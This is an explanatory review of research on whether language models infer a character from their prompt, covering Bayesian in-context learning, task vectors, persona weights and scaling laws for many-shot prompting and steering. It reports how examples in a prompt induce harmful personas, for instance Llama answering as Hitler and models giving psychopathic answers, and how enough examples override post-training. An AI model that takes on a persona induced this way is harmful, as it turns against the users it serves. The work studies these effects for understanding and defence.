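# Do language models infer their character from the prompt?

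## What would it mean for a model to infer its character from the prompt?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by continuing the text it is given. It can often infer the task a user wants done from a few examples in that text. Given three English words with their French equivalents, for instance, it will translate a fourth. Some researchers think a model infers its character, meaning its traits, values and manner, in the same way, from its instructions and the conversation so far. Others think that character comes mostly from training and that the conversation only disturbs it, or that a model that seems to change character is just role-playing.

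Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same questions in different conversations, without retraining it in between. When a question about its identity opened a fresh conversation, the model answered as an AI assistant. When the question followed about fifteen short biographical exchanges, in which the model appeared to have said things like "I was born in Austria near the German border", it answered as Adolf Hitler almost every time. Its answers on unrelated matters also became more harmful, although the exchanges covered only topics like favourite music and daily habits, and no single one was enough to identify Hitler. Kim, Berczi and Ududec later produced the same change of identity, again without retraining, with nine different figures in thirteen models.

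### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply grows one token at a time.

In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. Predicting well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

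Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by post-training. They train it on example dialogues and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of reply they prefer. The dialogues follow a chat format, in which the user's turns alternate with those of the Assistant, the default character that post-training gives the model. A developer usually places a system prompt before the first turn, which sets out the model's role and rules. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies form a single sequence in the model's context, and any of them can affect the next token.

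In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt alone, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. It can give a model something like a character even without post-training. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 researchers made a passable assistant from a base model by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Many-shot prompting uses the same method with dozens to thousands of examples.

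As a language model reads a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one text to another. Researchers can average the activations over texts that display a trait, then subtract the average over texts that don't. In a method called steering, they add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it writes, or subtract it, which often makes the trait stronger or weaker without any change to the prompt.

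### Latent variables, dispositions and personas

A latent variable is one we don't observe directly but can infer from its effects. In the theory of in-context learning, the latent variable is usually the task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each document as the product of a hidden task or intent, which a model has to infer from the prompt to predict the text well. When we ask whether a model infers its character from the prompt, the latent variable is a person instead of a task.

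*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that psychologists define personality by enduring patterns that shape thought, feeling and behaviour across many situations. A disposition is one of these patterns, for example a tendency to flatter. A persona is a character with a set of dispositions that a model can portray, so an accent or a turn of phrase is not enough to make one. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored models separately on how fully they spoke as a persona and on how far their behaviour shifted on questions involving values. Most combinations of model, persona and method scored high on voice and low on behaviour, so an experiment that measures only voice can overstate how much of a character has changed.

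### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief. Suppose that one person in ten is habitually sarcastic, so that the prior odds that a stranger is sarcastic are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each remark the stranger makes is three times as likely to come from a sarcastic speaker as from a sincere one. The rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if sarcastic ÷ probability of the evidence if sincere)

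Each remark triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9 after the first, 9:9 after the second and 27:9 after the third. The probability rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and, after five remarks, 96%. It rises fastest in the middle and then levels off, even though every remark carries the same weight.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In log odds, the listener starts at about −2.2, each remark adds 1.1, and zero means even odds. A rare hypothesis therefore needs only a few more remarks to become likely. If only one stranger in a thousand were sarcastic, sarcasm would become more likely than not at the seventh remark. This assumes that each remark is independent evidence, so a speaker who repeats one joke seven times should not add 1.1 each time.

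### The hypothesis

Put a persona in place of sarcasm and the whole context in place of the remarks. The hypothesis is that a model's reply is a weighted mixture of what different personas would write, with weights that follow Bayes's rule:

P(reply | context) = sum over personas c of P(reply | c, context) × P(c | context)

The prior is the weight that training gives each persona before the model has read anything, and in a post-trained model most of that weight is on the Assistant. According to *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025), a model infers properties of the process that generated the text, and in a conversation that inference is the assistant's persona. A model can infer in this sense without deliberating, as a spam filter does.

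The formula alone rules out almost nothing, because any behaviour can be described as a mixture of personas if one invents a new persona for each context. It becomes a falsifiable claim only if the personas are reasonably few, each behaves the same way wherever it appears, and their weights change as the evidence requires. Many researchers also claim that some quantity in the activations tracks the personas' weights and that changing this quantity changes the character, much as a "task vector" in the activations can represent an inferred task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which matches personas to tasks item by item, notes that nobody knows a real model's prior over personas. This limits how strict any test can be. Researchers can compute the correct answer in a synthetic task and compare the network with it, but with personas they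 can only check whether behaviour changes as if some such prior existed.

An early paper on the idea, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these inferred states then drive what it writes. For example, a writer who thinks that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other odd beliefs, and a model has to guess them to predict the next sentence well. To demonstrate this, Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles in which A-authors believed one set of propositions, B-authors believed another, and O-authors believed both, contradictions included. A small neural network learned to predict the articles without being told which type of author wrote each one. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout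 of the network's activations identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-authors, it wrote A-propositions 89% of the time. The experiment shows that learning to predict text can be enough for a model to infer an author's beliefs. It is weak evidence about the character of a commercial chatbot, because the toy world contained nothing to learn except who believed what.

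The pseudonymous writer janus generalized this picture in the essay *Simulators* (2022), comparing the trained network to the laws of physics and its characters to things that evolve under those laws. Janus argued that crediting the network with opinions that depend on the prompt is like concluding, when a student fails an exam, that physics has not mastered the course material. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) likens a chatbot to an improvising actor who keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not settled on one, and if the player regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Both works are mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues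 extend the idea to finished assistants with their persona selection model, in which post-training refines one of the many personas a base model can portray.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, wrote the hypothesis in log odds, with a target persona on one side and everything else on the other, and drew testable consequences from it. Together with what follows from Andreas's argument, the predictions are these:

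- Evidence should add up. Each example of a persona's behaviour should raise that persona's log odds by an amount that depends on how distinctive the example is, and counterexamples should lower them again.
- Behaviour should switch at a threshold. Equal steps in log odds make little difference to a probability far from 50% and a large difference near it, so a long run of examples may do almost nothing before a few more change the character outright. A curve of this shape is weak evidence by itself, because many other processes produce one.
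- One trait should bring others with it. If people who write ruthlessly about business also tend to write coldly about friendship, then examples of ruthlessness should change what the model writes about friends, even though no example mentions them.
- Prompts and steering should be interchangeable. In Bigelow and colleagues' account steering changes a persona's prior odds while examples supply the likelihood ratios, so their effects add. For the listener above, tripling the prior odds of sarcasm would save exactly one remark. A steering vector of a given strength should likewise replace a predictable number of examples.
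- The supposed author should matter. A cruel sentence that nobody asked for, in the Assistant's own earlier turn, is strong evidence about the Assistant. The same sentence is weak evidence if the user had asked for a villain's speech, since a kind assistant would have written it too and the likelihood ratio is close to one.

### Three rival explanations

The simplest alternative is that training gives the model one fixed character, and its answers vary randomly around it from one conversation to the next, as a person's answers to a questionnaire vary a little from day to day.

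The model may instead be copying surface patterns. In that case, it continues the format, vocabulary and pattern of answers in its context, but nothing inside it represents a person.

A model might also treat a list of biographical facts as a request to play a part, and comply because post-training has taught it to do what users want. In that case, the Assistant's own dispositions would remain in place while it played the part.

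Noise is a poor explanation for the Hitler experiment, where the change is large and always in the direction of the facts. Copying is harder to rule out, but it doesn't easily explain cases where the context contains nothing relevant to copy. In the experiments of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, the context held only nonsensical two-choice questions and a persona's answers to them. The questions were the same for every persona and unrelated to safety, yet the models then answered safety questions in line with whichever persona had given the answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read long political texts and then answer survey questions, with the sentences closest in meaning to each question blanked out. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position 90% of the time when nothing was blanked out,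 and between 83% and 90% of the time when ten to two hundred sentences were. Something in the text as a whole caused these changes, but it could have been the tone or vocabulary as well as an author the model inferred.

Obedience is the most serious of the three. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, Llama's output included a remark that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction by examples is "largely role-play". But obedience still requires inference, because a model can't comply with an unstated request to play Hitler without working out from a birthplace and some habits that Hitler is the part. The disagreement is over whether the model has inferred which character it has or which character the user would like to see.

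Looking inside the model helps only somewhat. A model will state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, as Aristotle, assert the opposite. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this behavior in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones, and applied them while models played historical figures. Prompting and in-context examples changed what the models said but changed the probe scores rather little, as one would expect if the models were just obeying the prompt. The small shift was selective, however. For all fifteen personas in the main experiment, system prompts led falsehoods the persona would have believed to score closer to true than comparable falsehoods the persona would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to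 how likely a statement is to appear rather than to belief. If so, the selective shift is evidence that the model has worked out who is speaking, but doesn't show whether it has taken on that speaker's character.

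## How does a model represent a task it has inferred from examples?

Tasks are easier to study than characters because researchers can invent them and calculate the correct inference exactly. The hypothesis about personas uses mathematics from research on tasks, so any part of it that is false for tasks is unlikely to be true for characters.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Nobody trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to learn from examples, and a prompt made of examples doesn't look much like ordinary text. Yet if the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to go from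 name to nationality to occupation, and a model that can tell early on that it is reading a biography will predict the rest better. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring the hidden "concept" behind a document, and a prompt full of examples draws on the same ability:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

This is the persona formula with concepts in place of personas. After n examples, a rival concept's odds against the true one equal its prior odds times exp(n × r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, those odds shrink exponentially. However, each join between examples adds some misleading evidence, because "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a real biography. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's prediction becomes the best possible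 one whenever the information inside each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text per join.

They tested this on an artificial language with five concepts, each one a set of rules for moving between hidden states that emit tokens. Networks trained on 1,000 documents in this language became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all large language models) was 85% accurate. Extra examples didn't help when the training documents came from only one concept, or when they were random text that included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so the improvement depended on the hidden concepts.

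Two of their results fit less well with ideal inference. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although a reasoner who treated the examples as independent evidence would ignore their order. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. The theorem covers only the recognition of concepts the model already has, and assumes the model has fitted its training text perfectly. It describes only the model's outputs, so it does not show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the inferred concept.

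### Task vectors and function vectors

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every position in the text has a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand activations. Attention heads, small components within each layer, carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, suspected that a model first compresses the examples into a description of the task and then applies that description to the query. Their test separates the two steps:

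1. Give the model some examples and an irrelevant query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow, after a layer somewhere in the middle of the stack. This is the task vector. Because the query was a dummy, the vector can't contain anything about the real one.
3. Start again with only "Corn →", and no examples.
4. When the computation reaches the same layer, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

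If the vector contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow". Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in view. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could even override examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained examples of turning verbs into the past tense but the hidden state contained a vector for turning them into "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

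Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about a task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the task. Then they ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the unscrambled prompts. The increase in the probability of the correct answer measured how much that head contributed. They repeated this for every head and every task. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect and summed those heads' average outputs for a given task. They called the sum a function vector.

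Adding the vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. These figures count only queries that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 68% of the time with it. Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the later layers and doesn't contain the procedure itself.

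These experiments show that a single vector is often enough to make a model perform a task, but not that every task has such a vector or that there is one correct way to find it. According to *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers don't agree on how to compute a task vector, and existing methods did badly when the task was a numerical function instead of a word puzzle. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch formed task vectors on their own, but that there was no evidence of them with one of the prompt formats tested.

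### Weights that behave like probabilities

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* examines what happens to the vector when the examples leave the task in doubt. Yan, Yang and Zhong trained a six-layer transformer to predict the rolls of biased dice. Each training sequence consisted of up to 128 simulated rolls of one die, picked at random from three. The network received the rolls but never a label for the die. Because the researchers knew each die's probabilities, they could compute the exact posterior (the probability of each die given the rolls so far). They multiplied the probabilities of the observed faces under each die, then rescaled the three products to sum to one.

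They defined a die's task vector as the average hidden state late in that die's sequences, minus the average over all the dice. At any point in a sequence, the hidden state was then close to a sum:

hidden state ≈ average state + weighted sum of the task vectors + token term

The token term encodes the latest roll. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and they turned out to approximate the posterior probabilities.

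Suppose there are only two dice. Die A shows a six half the time and every other face one time in ten. Die B is fair. Both were equally common in training, so the odds start out even. The first roll is a six, which is three times as likely with die A, and this makes the odds 3 to 1 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. Now pretend that a hidden state has only two numbers. Let the average state be (1, 1), the task vectors (4, 0) for A and (−4, 0) for B, and the token term for a six (0, 2). The task vectors are opposites because both measure distance from a common average. The hidden state is

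(1, 1) + 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (−4, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 3)

The task part is (2, 0), halfway from the centre to die A. The later layers should now give another six a probability of 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/6, or about 0.42, whereas a network that simply settled on the likelier die would give it 0.5. If the next roll is also a six, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the task part moves to (3.2, 0). The second six moves the state less than the first, because distance along this line measures probability and not log odds. (Bigelow and colleagues have steering add to the log odds, which this geometry wouldn't produce directly.)

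Yan and colleagues got similar results with two other kinds of task: noisy linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it). For the Markov chains, the weights accounted for 98% of the variation in the exact posterior, compared with 16% when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors.

A match like this could still be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. To check, they replaced the weights with values they chose and measured how far the network's predictions were from those implied by the new mixture. The distance, measured as KL divergence (zero for identical predictions), fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice. When they first swapped two of the Markov chains' task vectors, it fell only to 0.14. Predicting from the single most likely task would have left a distance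 of 0.09, so the later layers were using the whole mixture. In similar experiments, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) moved the task vector from one sequence into another, and the later part of the network then took its transition probabilities from the transplanted vector alone.

All of these networks were tiny and had been trained only on the experimenters' data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on six ordinary open models, filling their prompts with output from 40 artificial processes whose hidden states follow known probabilities. A linear readout of the activations predicted the exact posterior over those hidden states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This posterior concerns the current state of a process, not which process is running.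 The result is still good evidence that models trained on ordinary text can keep something close to a correct posterior in their activations, at least when the context consists of clean statistical data.

### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

A mixture of known dice can't represent every possible die. If all three dice in training rarely show a two, no weighting of them will make a two likely, however many twos come up. The network could instead count the faces it has seen and predict from the count. This method doesn't require remembering any particular die, but it also can't use what the network learned about the dice in training.

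Yan and colleagues found both methods in the same network. Three common tasks made up 90% of its training data, and between one and 1,024 rare tasks made up the rest. They then tested the network on tasks it had never seen. When trained on few rare tasks, it treated an unfamiliar task as a mixture of those it knew. I call this retrieval only in the sense that it reuses stored tasks. When trained on many rare tasks, it learned the new task from running counts and similar statistics of the context.

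Increasing the number of rare tasks mattered mainly because each one then made up less of the training data. In the Markov-chain experiments, the network switched from retrieval to learning from context at roughly 150 rare tasks. When each rare task's share of the data was held fixed, the network kept using retrieval at every number up to 256. A network seems to learn from context when each task appears too rarely in training to be memorized. The networks in Xie and colleagues' experiments had only five concepts to memorize and little pressure to develop another method, so their failure on unseen concepts may not extend to networks trained on many more.

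The two methods use different parts of the hidden state. With many rare tasks in training, the activations for unfamiliar tasks lay almost at right angles to the task vectors, so changing one barely affects the other. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. Yan and colleagues ran a better test by deleting the directions and measuring the damage as a share of everything the network gains from context. For the dice, deleting the task-vector directions did 211% damage on the common dice, which left the network worse off than with no context, and 12% on new dice. Deleting the directions they had identified for new dice did 4% damage on the common dice and 96% on new ones.

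The researchers found the same geometry in 11 of 12 pretrained models, using word tasks such as translating into French or forming the past tense. The weights identified the task no better than chance after one example, but at least 97% of the time after four. Odd variants of the tasks, such as writing a word twice in a row, produced hidden states mostly outside the space of the familiar tasks. The researchers didn't alter the activations of these larger models, so the causal evidence comes from the small networks.

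### Where a single vector fails

For dice, a few counts summarize everything that matters in the past, but this doesn't work for balanced brackets, because a closing bracket may belong to a much earlier opening one. Yan and colleagues scattered the characters of a balanced string of 20 brackets among random symbols and trained a transformer to predict the resulting sequence. If the network had a task vector for each string, the string and the last few brackets should largely determine the hidden state. But where a bracket had a distant partner, these left almost all of the variation in the hidden state unexplained. A running count of unclosed brackets left 58 to 84% unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left about 3%. The hidden state retained the whole history of brackets and never settled on a fixed vector for the task.

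A single vector also fails on some simple tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjectured that a task vector works like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. (The version published in 2026 calls it a "representative demonstration".) In a simplified transformer, learning from one example with input x and output y gives the matrix W = y xᵀ, which has rank one, meaning that it sends every input to some multiple of y.

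Switching the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", requires the matrix W to satisfy both Wx = y and Wy = x. Everything W produces lies on a single line, so x and y both lie on it, and x = c × y for some number c. Then Wx = c × Wy = c × x = c² × y. Since Wx = y, c must be 1 or −1. One blended example can therefore handle a two-way task only if x and y are identical or exact opposites.

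Llama-7B, a much more complicated network, failed in the same way. With ten examples in the prompt, it switched the case of letters perfectly. With a task vector instead, it scored 91% when every letter had to become upper case and 99% when every letter had to become lower case, but 55% when it had to switch each letter to the other case. It usually produced the right letter, but the case was close to random. Antonyms were an exception, with 73% accuracy from a task vector and 83% from examples in the prompt.

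The model did the task perfectly when given the examples, so its own representation must contain more than one additive vector. Inserting several vectors at once helped a little. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) proposes a replacement that also multiplies the outputs of attention heads, so its effect can depend on the input. This could matter for character when a disposition depends on the situation. For example, a single "flattery" vector may badly represent someone who flatters superiors and bullies subordinates.

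### The same measurement on personas

Yan and colleagues also applied their method to personas, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it a list of first-person statements such as "I don't really care what others think about me", followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:", and recorded the hidden state at the end of the cue. They used three personas, which they labelled psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. For each persona, they averaged the hidden state over three lists of 128 statements to get a task vector, then measured the weights on new lists of different lengths. These are the results for psychopathy:

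| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation the task vectors explain | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The final weight on the demonstrated persona averaged 0.96 across the three personas, and a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave nearly the same figure. This shows that different statements by the same persona lead the model to much the same hidden state. It doesn't show that the model is 96% sure who is speaking. The task vectors came from lists of 128 statements, so another list of 128 statements from the same persona should produce a similar vector. When the researchers built a vector from two of a persona's three lists and measured the third against it, they got 0.94.

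These weights can't be compared with an exact posterior because the prior over personas is unknown. Computing the posterior would also require the probability of each statement under every character the model could portray. The fit also forces the weights on the three chosen personas to add up to one, so it can't show whether the model assigns any probability to a fourth.

Another result looks less Bayesian than the final weights do. Yan and colleagues mixed psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with the fraction of psychopathy statements (a correlation of 0.985). They interpret this as graded belief, but if the statements' author had to be one persona or the other, the weight should jump. Suppose each statement favours its own persona by 3 to 1. A list with 24 psychopathy statements and 8 science statements then has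 a net 16 in favour of psychopathy, which makes the odds about 43 million to 1, so the weight should be close to its maximum. A running average of the statements would produce a straight line. A straight line would also fit a model that infers a single author with both traits, since many callous people are interested in science.

The signal was clearest in early layers, at layer 6 of 32 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. This makes averaging a little more plausible, because a network can do little more than pool information from its input in layers this early.

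Another version of the test gives modest evidence that the weights are related to behaviour. The prompt contained questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" with a persona's answers, and the model had to answer one more. As the number of answered questions grew, the weight on the persona and the log odds of an answer in character rose together, with a correlation of 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. The evidence is only modest because any two quantities that rise steadily with the length of the prompt will correlate.

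### From tasks to character

If personas work like tasks, a few examples should change behaviour on unrelated matters more when they point to a type of person familiar from training than when they describe an arbitrary collection of habits. The biographical facts about Hitler could lead the model to adopt his politics because it had learned both together. If an invented character resembled nobody in the training data, the model could continue whatever the prompt demonstrates, but would have no stored character from which to fill in the rest. Most invented characters will fall somewhere in between, since they are usually made of familiar traits.

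Unlike evidence about a task, evidence about character depends on who is speaking. The pair "cat → cats" demonstrates the same task whoever wrote it. The persona test with lists of statements used a block of text by an unnamed author, with no user or Assistant. A model could form the same vector while reading a novel with a psychopathic narrator, so finding the vector doesn't settle the question of role-play.

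Conversations may also depend on their history in a way that dice don't. A character might forgive an insult because of a promise made forty messages earlier, and a few weights on a few personas wouldn't record that promise. These vectors all come from examples, whereas developers mostly set a character with instructions, which may not affect the same part of the hidden state.

The most useful missing experiment would repeat with personas the intervention that worked for dice. Researchers would overwrite a model's weights for two personas with, say, 0.75 and 0.25, and check whether its answers matched that mixture of the two personas' answers. Yan and colleagues list steering along persona task vectors as future work.

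## How much evidence in the prompt does it take to change a model's behaviour?

Researchers can also measure how fast examples change a model's answers without looking inside the model. They add examples to a many-shot prompt, measure how likely the model is to continue the behaviour in them, and look for a formula that relates this likelihood to the number of examples.

### The power law of 2024

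In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues prompted models with yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, each paired with the answer that a person with the trait would give. About 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to answer as that person would.

The researchers described the curve in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the persona's answer. A certain answer has zero surprise and an unlikely one has a lot. The average surprise followed a power law:

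surprise after n examples = C × n^(−α) + floor

When the floor is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept and α sets how steeply it falls. Suppose C is 5 and α is 0.5. After one example, the persona's answer has a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7%. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the surprise, so the probability rises to 8% after 4 examples, 29% after 16 and 54% after 64.

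Larger models had steeper slopes and so needed fewer examples. Ordinary tasks unrelated to harmful behaviour also produced power laws. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the persona results came from the same mechanisms as the rest of in-context learning.

They also found that further training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept, which made the unwanted answers less likely when there were few examples or none. Neither kind of training reduced the slope, even when the training data included good replies to many-shot prompts. In the example above, if C doubles to 10, the model still reaches 54%, but after 256 examples instead of 64.

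A power law has no term for a persona or a task, so it doesn't explain why training would change the intercept but not the slope.

### A Bayesian version of the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes's rule instead. In its simplest form, the examples come either from the task they appear to demonstrate or from something else. The model's probability for the next example is then a mixture of two probabilities:

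P(next example) = w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

P⁺ is the probability of such an example if the demonstrated task is the right one, and P⁻ is its probability otherwise. The weight w is the posterior probability of the demonstrated task, and its odds after n examples are

w ÷ (1 − w) = (ρ⁺ ÷ ρ⁻) × (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^(K × n)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors, and K accounts for some examples being more informative than others. If the prior is 1%, P⁺ is 0.9, P⁻ is 0.3 and K is 1, each example triples the odds, which start at 1 to 99 and pass even at the fifth example. The predicted probability rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.73 after five, and levels off at 0.9.

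Arora and colleagues checked whether these quantities mean anything by training small networks on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, for which they knew the true priors. The five hidden processes were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. Longer examples produced a higher K. They also fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula's typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve.

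This advantage didn't carry over to commercial models. On seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the formulas performed about equally well when fitted to the whole curve. Arora and colleagues therefore call their results compatible with Bayesian learning and don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included three yes/no personality tests. Instruction tuning lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior still rose to its maximum. This matches what Anil and colleagues found, with the prior in place of the intercept. If we accept the formula, post-training makes an unwanted persona less likely at the start but leaves the model's knowledge of that persona intact.

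Results from the toy networks suggest that account is too simple. When Arora and colleagues trained them further on just one of the five processes, the prior shifted abruptly towards it once there was enough training data, and larger networks needed more data. But heavy training also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to correct continuations of the other four processes, so it damaged their knowledge as well as shifting the prior. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, even lowered these probabilities for the favoured process. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may leave a real model's knowledge intact only because it uses so little computing power compared with the first stage of training. If so, models with much heavier post-training could behave differently.

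### Putting examples and steering in one formula

In Arora and colleagues' formula, every example adds the same amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues let later examples count for less, and they added a term for steering:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength, the multiple of the steering vector that the researchers add (negative if they subtract it). The other four letters are constants that they estimate from the model's behaviour.

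The constant b is the persona's log prior odds, before any examples or steering.

The last term is the evidence from the examples. All the examples in these experiments contained the answer the persona would give, so the persona hypothesis gets every one of them right and its alternative gets every one wrong. If each wrong answer counts equally against the alternative, the evidence grows in proportion to N. That is faster than real models learn, as the power law implies. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assumed that the nth example contributes only A × n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The contributions add up to approximately

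A × (1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + N^(−α)) ≈ (A ÷ (1 − α)) × N^(1−α)

and γ is shorthand for A ÷ (1 − α). They took this discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which uses it for the progress a network makes during training. When α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the total evidence is the square root of N. The first example adds 1 to the log odds, the fourth adds 0.27 and the twenty-fifth adds 0.10. For an ideal reasoner, this discount would make sense only if later examples partly repeated earlier ones.

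The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If so, a weighted sum of the activations gives the persona's log odds, and adding m copies of a vector to the activations changes those log odds by m times a fixed amount, a, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior, because a prior is also the same for every prompt. The formula can't confirm that interpretation, because a constant amount of extra evidence would have the same effect.

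The probability of the persona is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)). Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the switching point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Suppose that b is −5, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that there is no steering. The log odds are then the square root of N, minus 5:

| Examples (N) | 0 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
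|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of the persona | 0.7% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.3% |

The first nine examples raise the probability by about 11 percentage points and the next sixteen raise it by 38. If b is −10 instead, the prior odds fall from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 22,000, and the switch comes at 100 examples, four times as many.

Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the first switch from 25 examples to 9, or 16 fewer. When b is −10, the same steering moves the switch from 100 examples to 64, or 36 fewer. The number of examples a steering vector replaces therefore depends on b, even though it adds the same amount to the log odds each time.

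The discount also affects how much a developer gains by lowering a persona's prior. Making the persona ten times rarer subtracts 2.3 from the log odds. In the earlier case, where each example tripled the odds under Arora and colleagues' formula, the model then needs about two more examples to switch, however rare the persona already was. With the discount, the switch moves from 25 to 53 examples when b starts at −5, and from 100 to 151 when b starts at −10. Under either formula, enough examples can still make the model switch to the persona.

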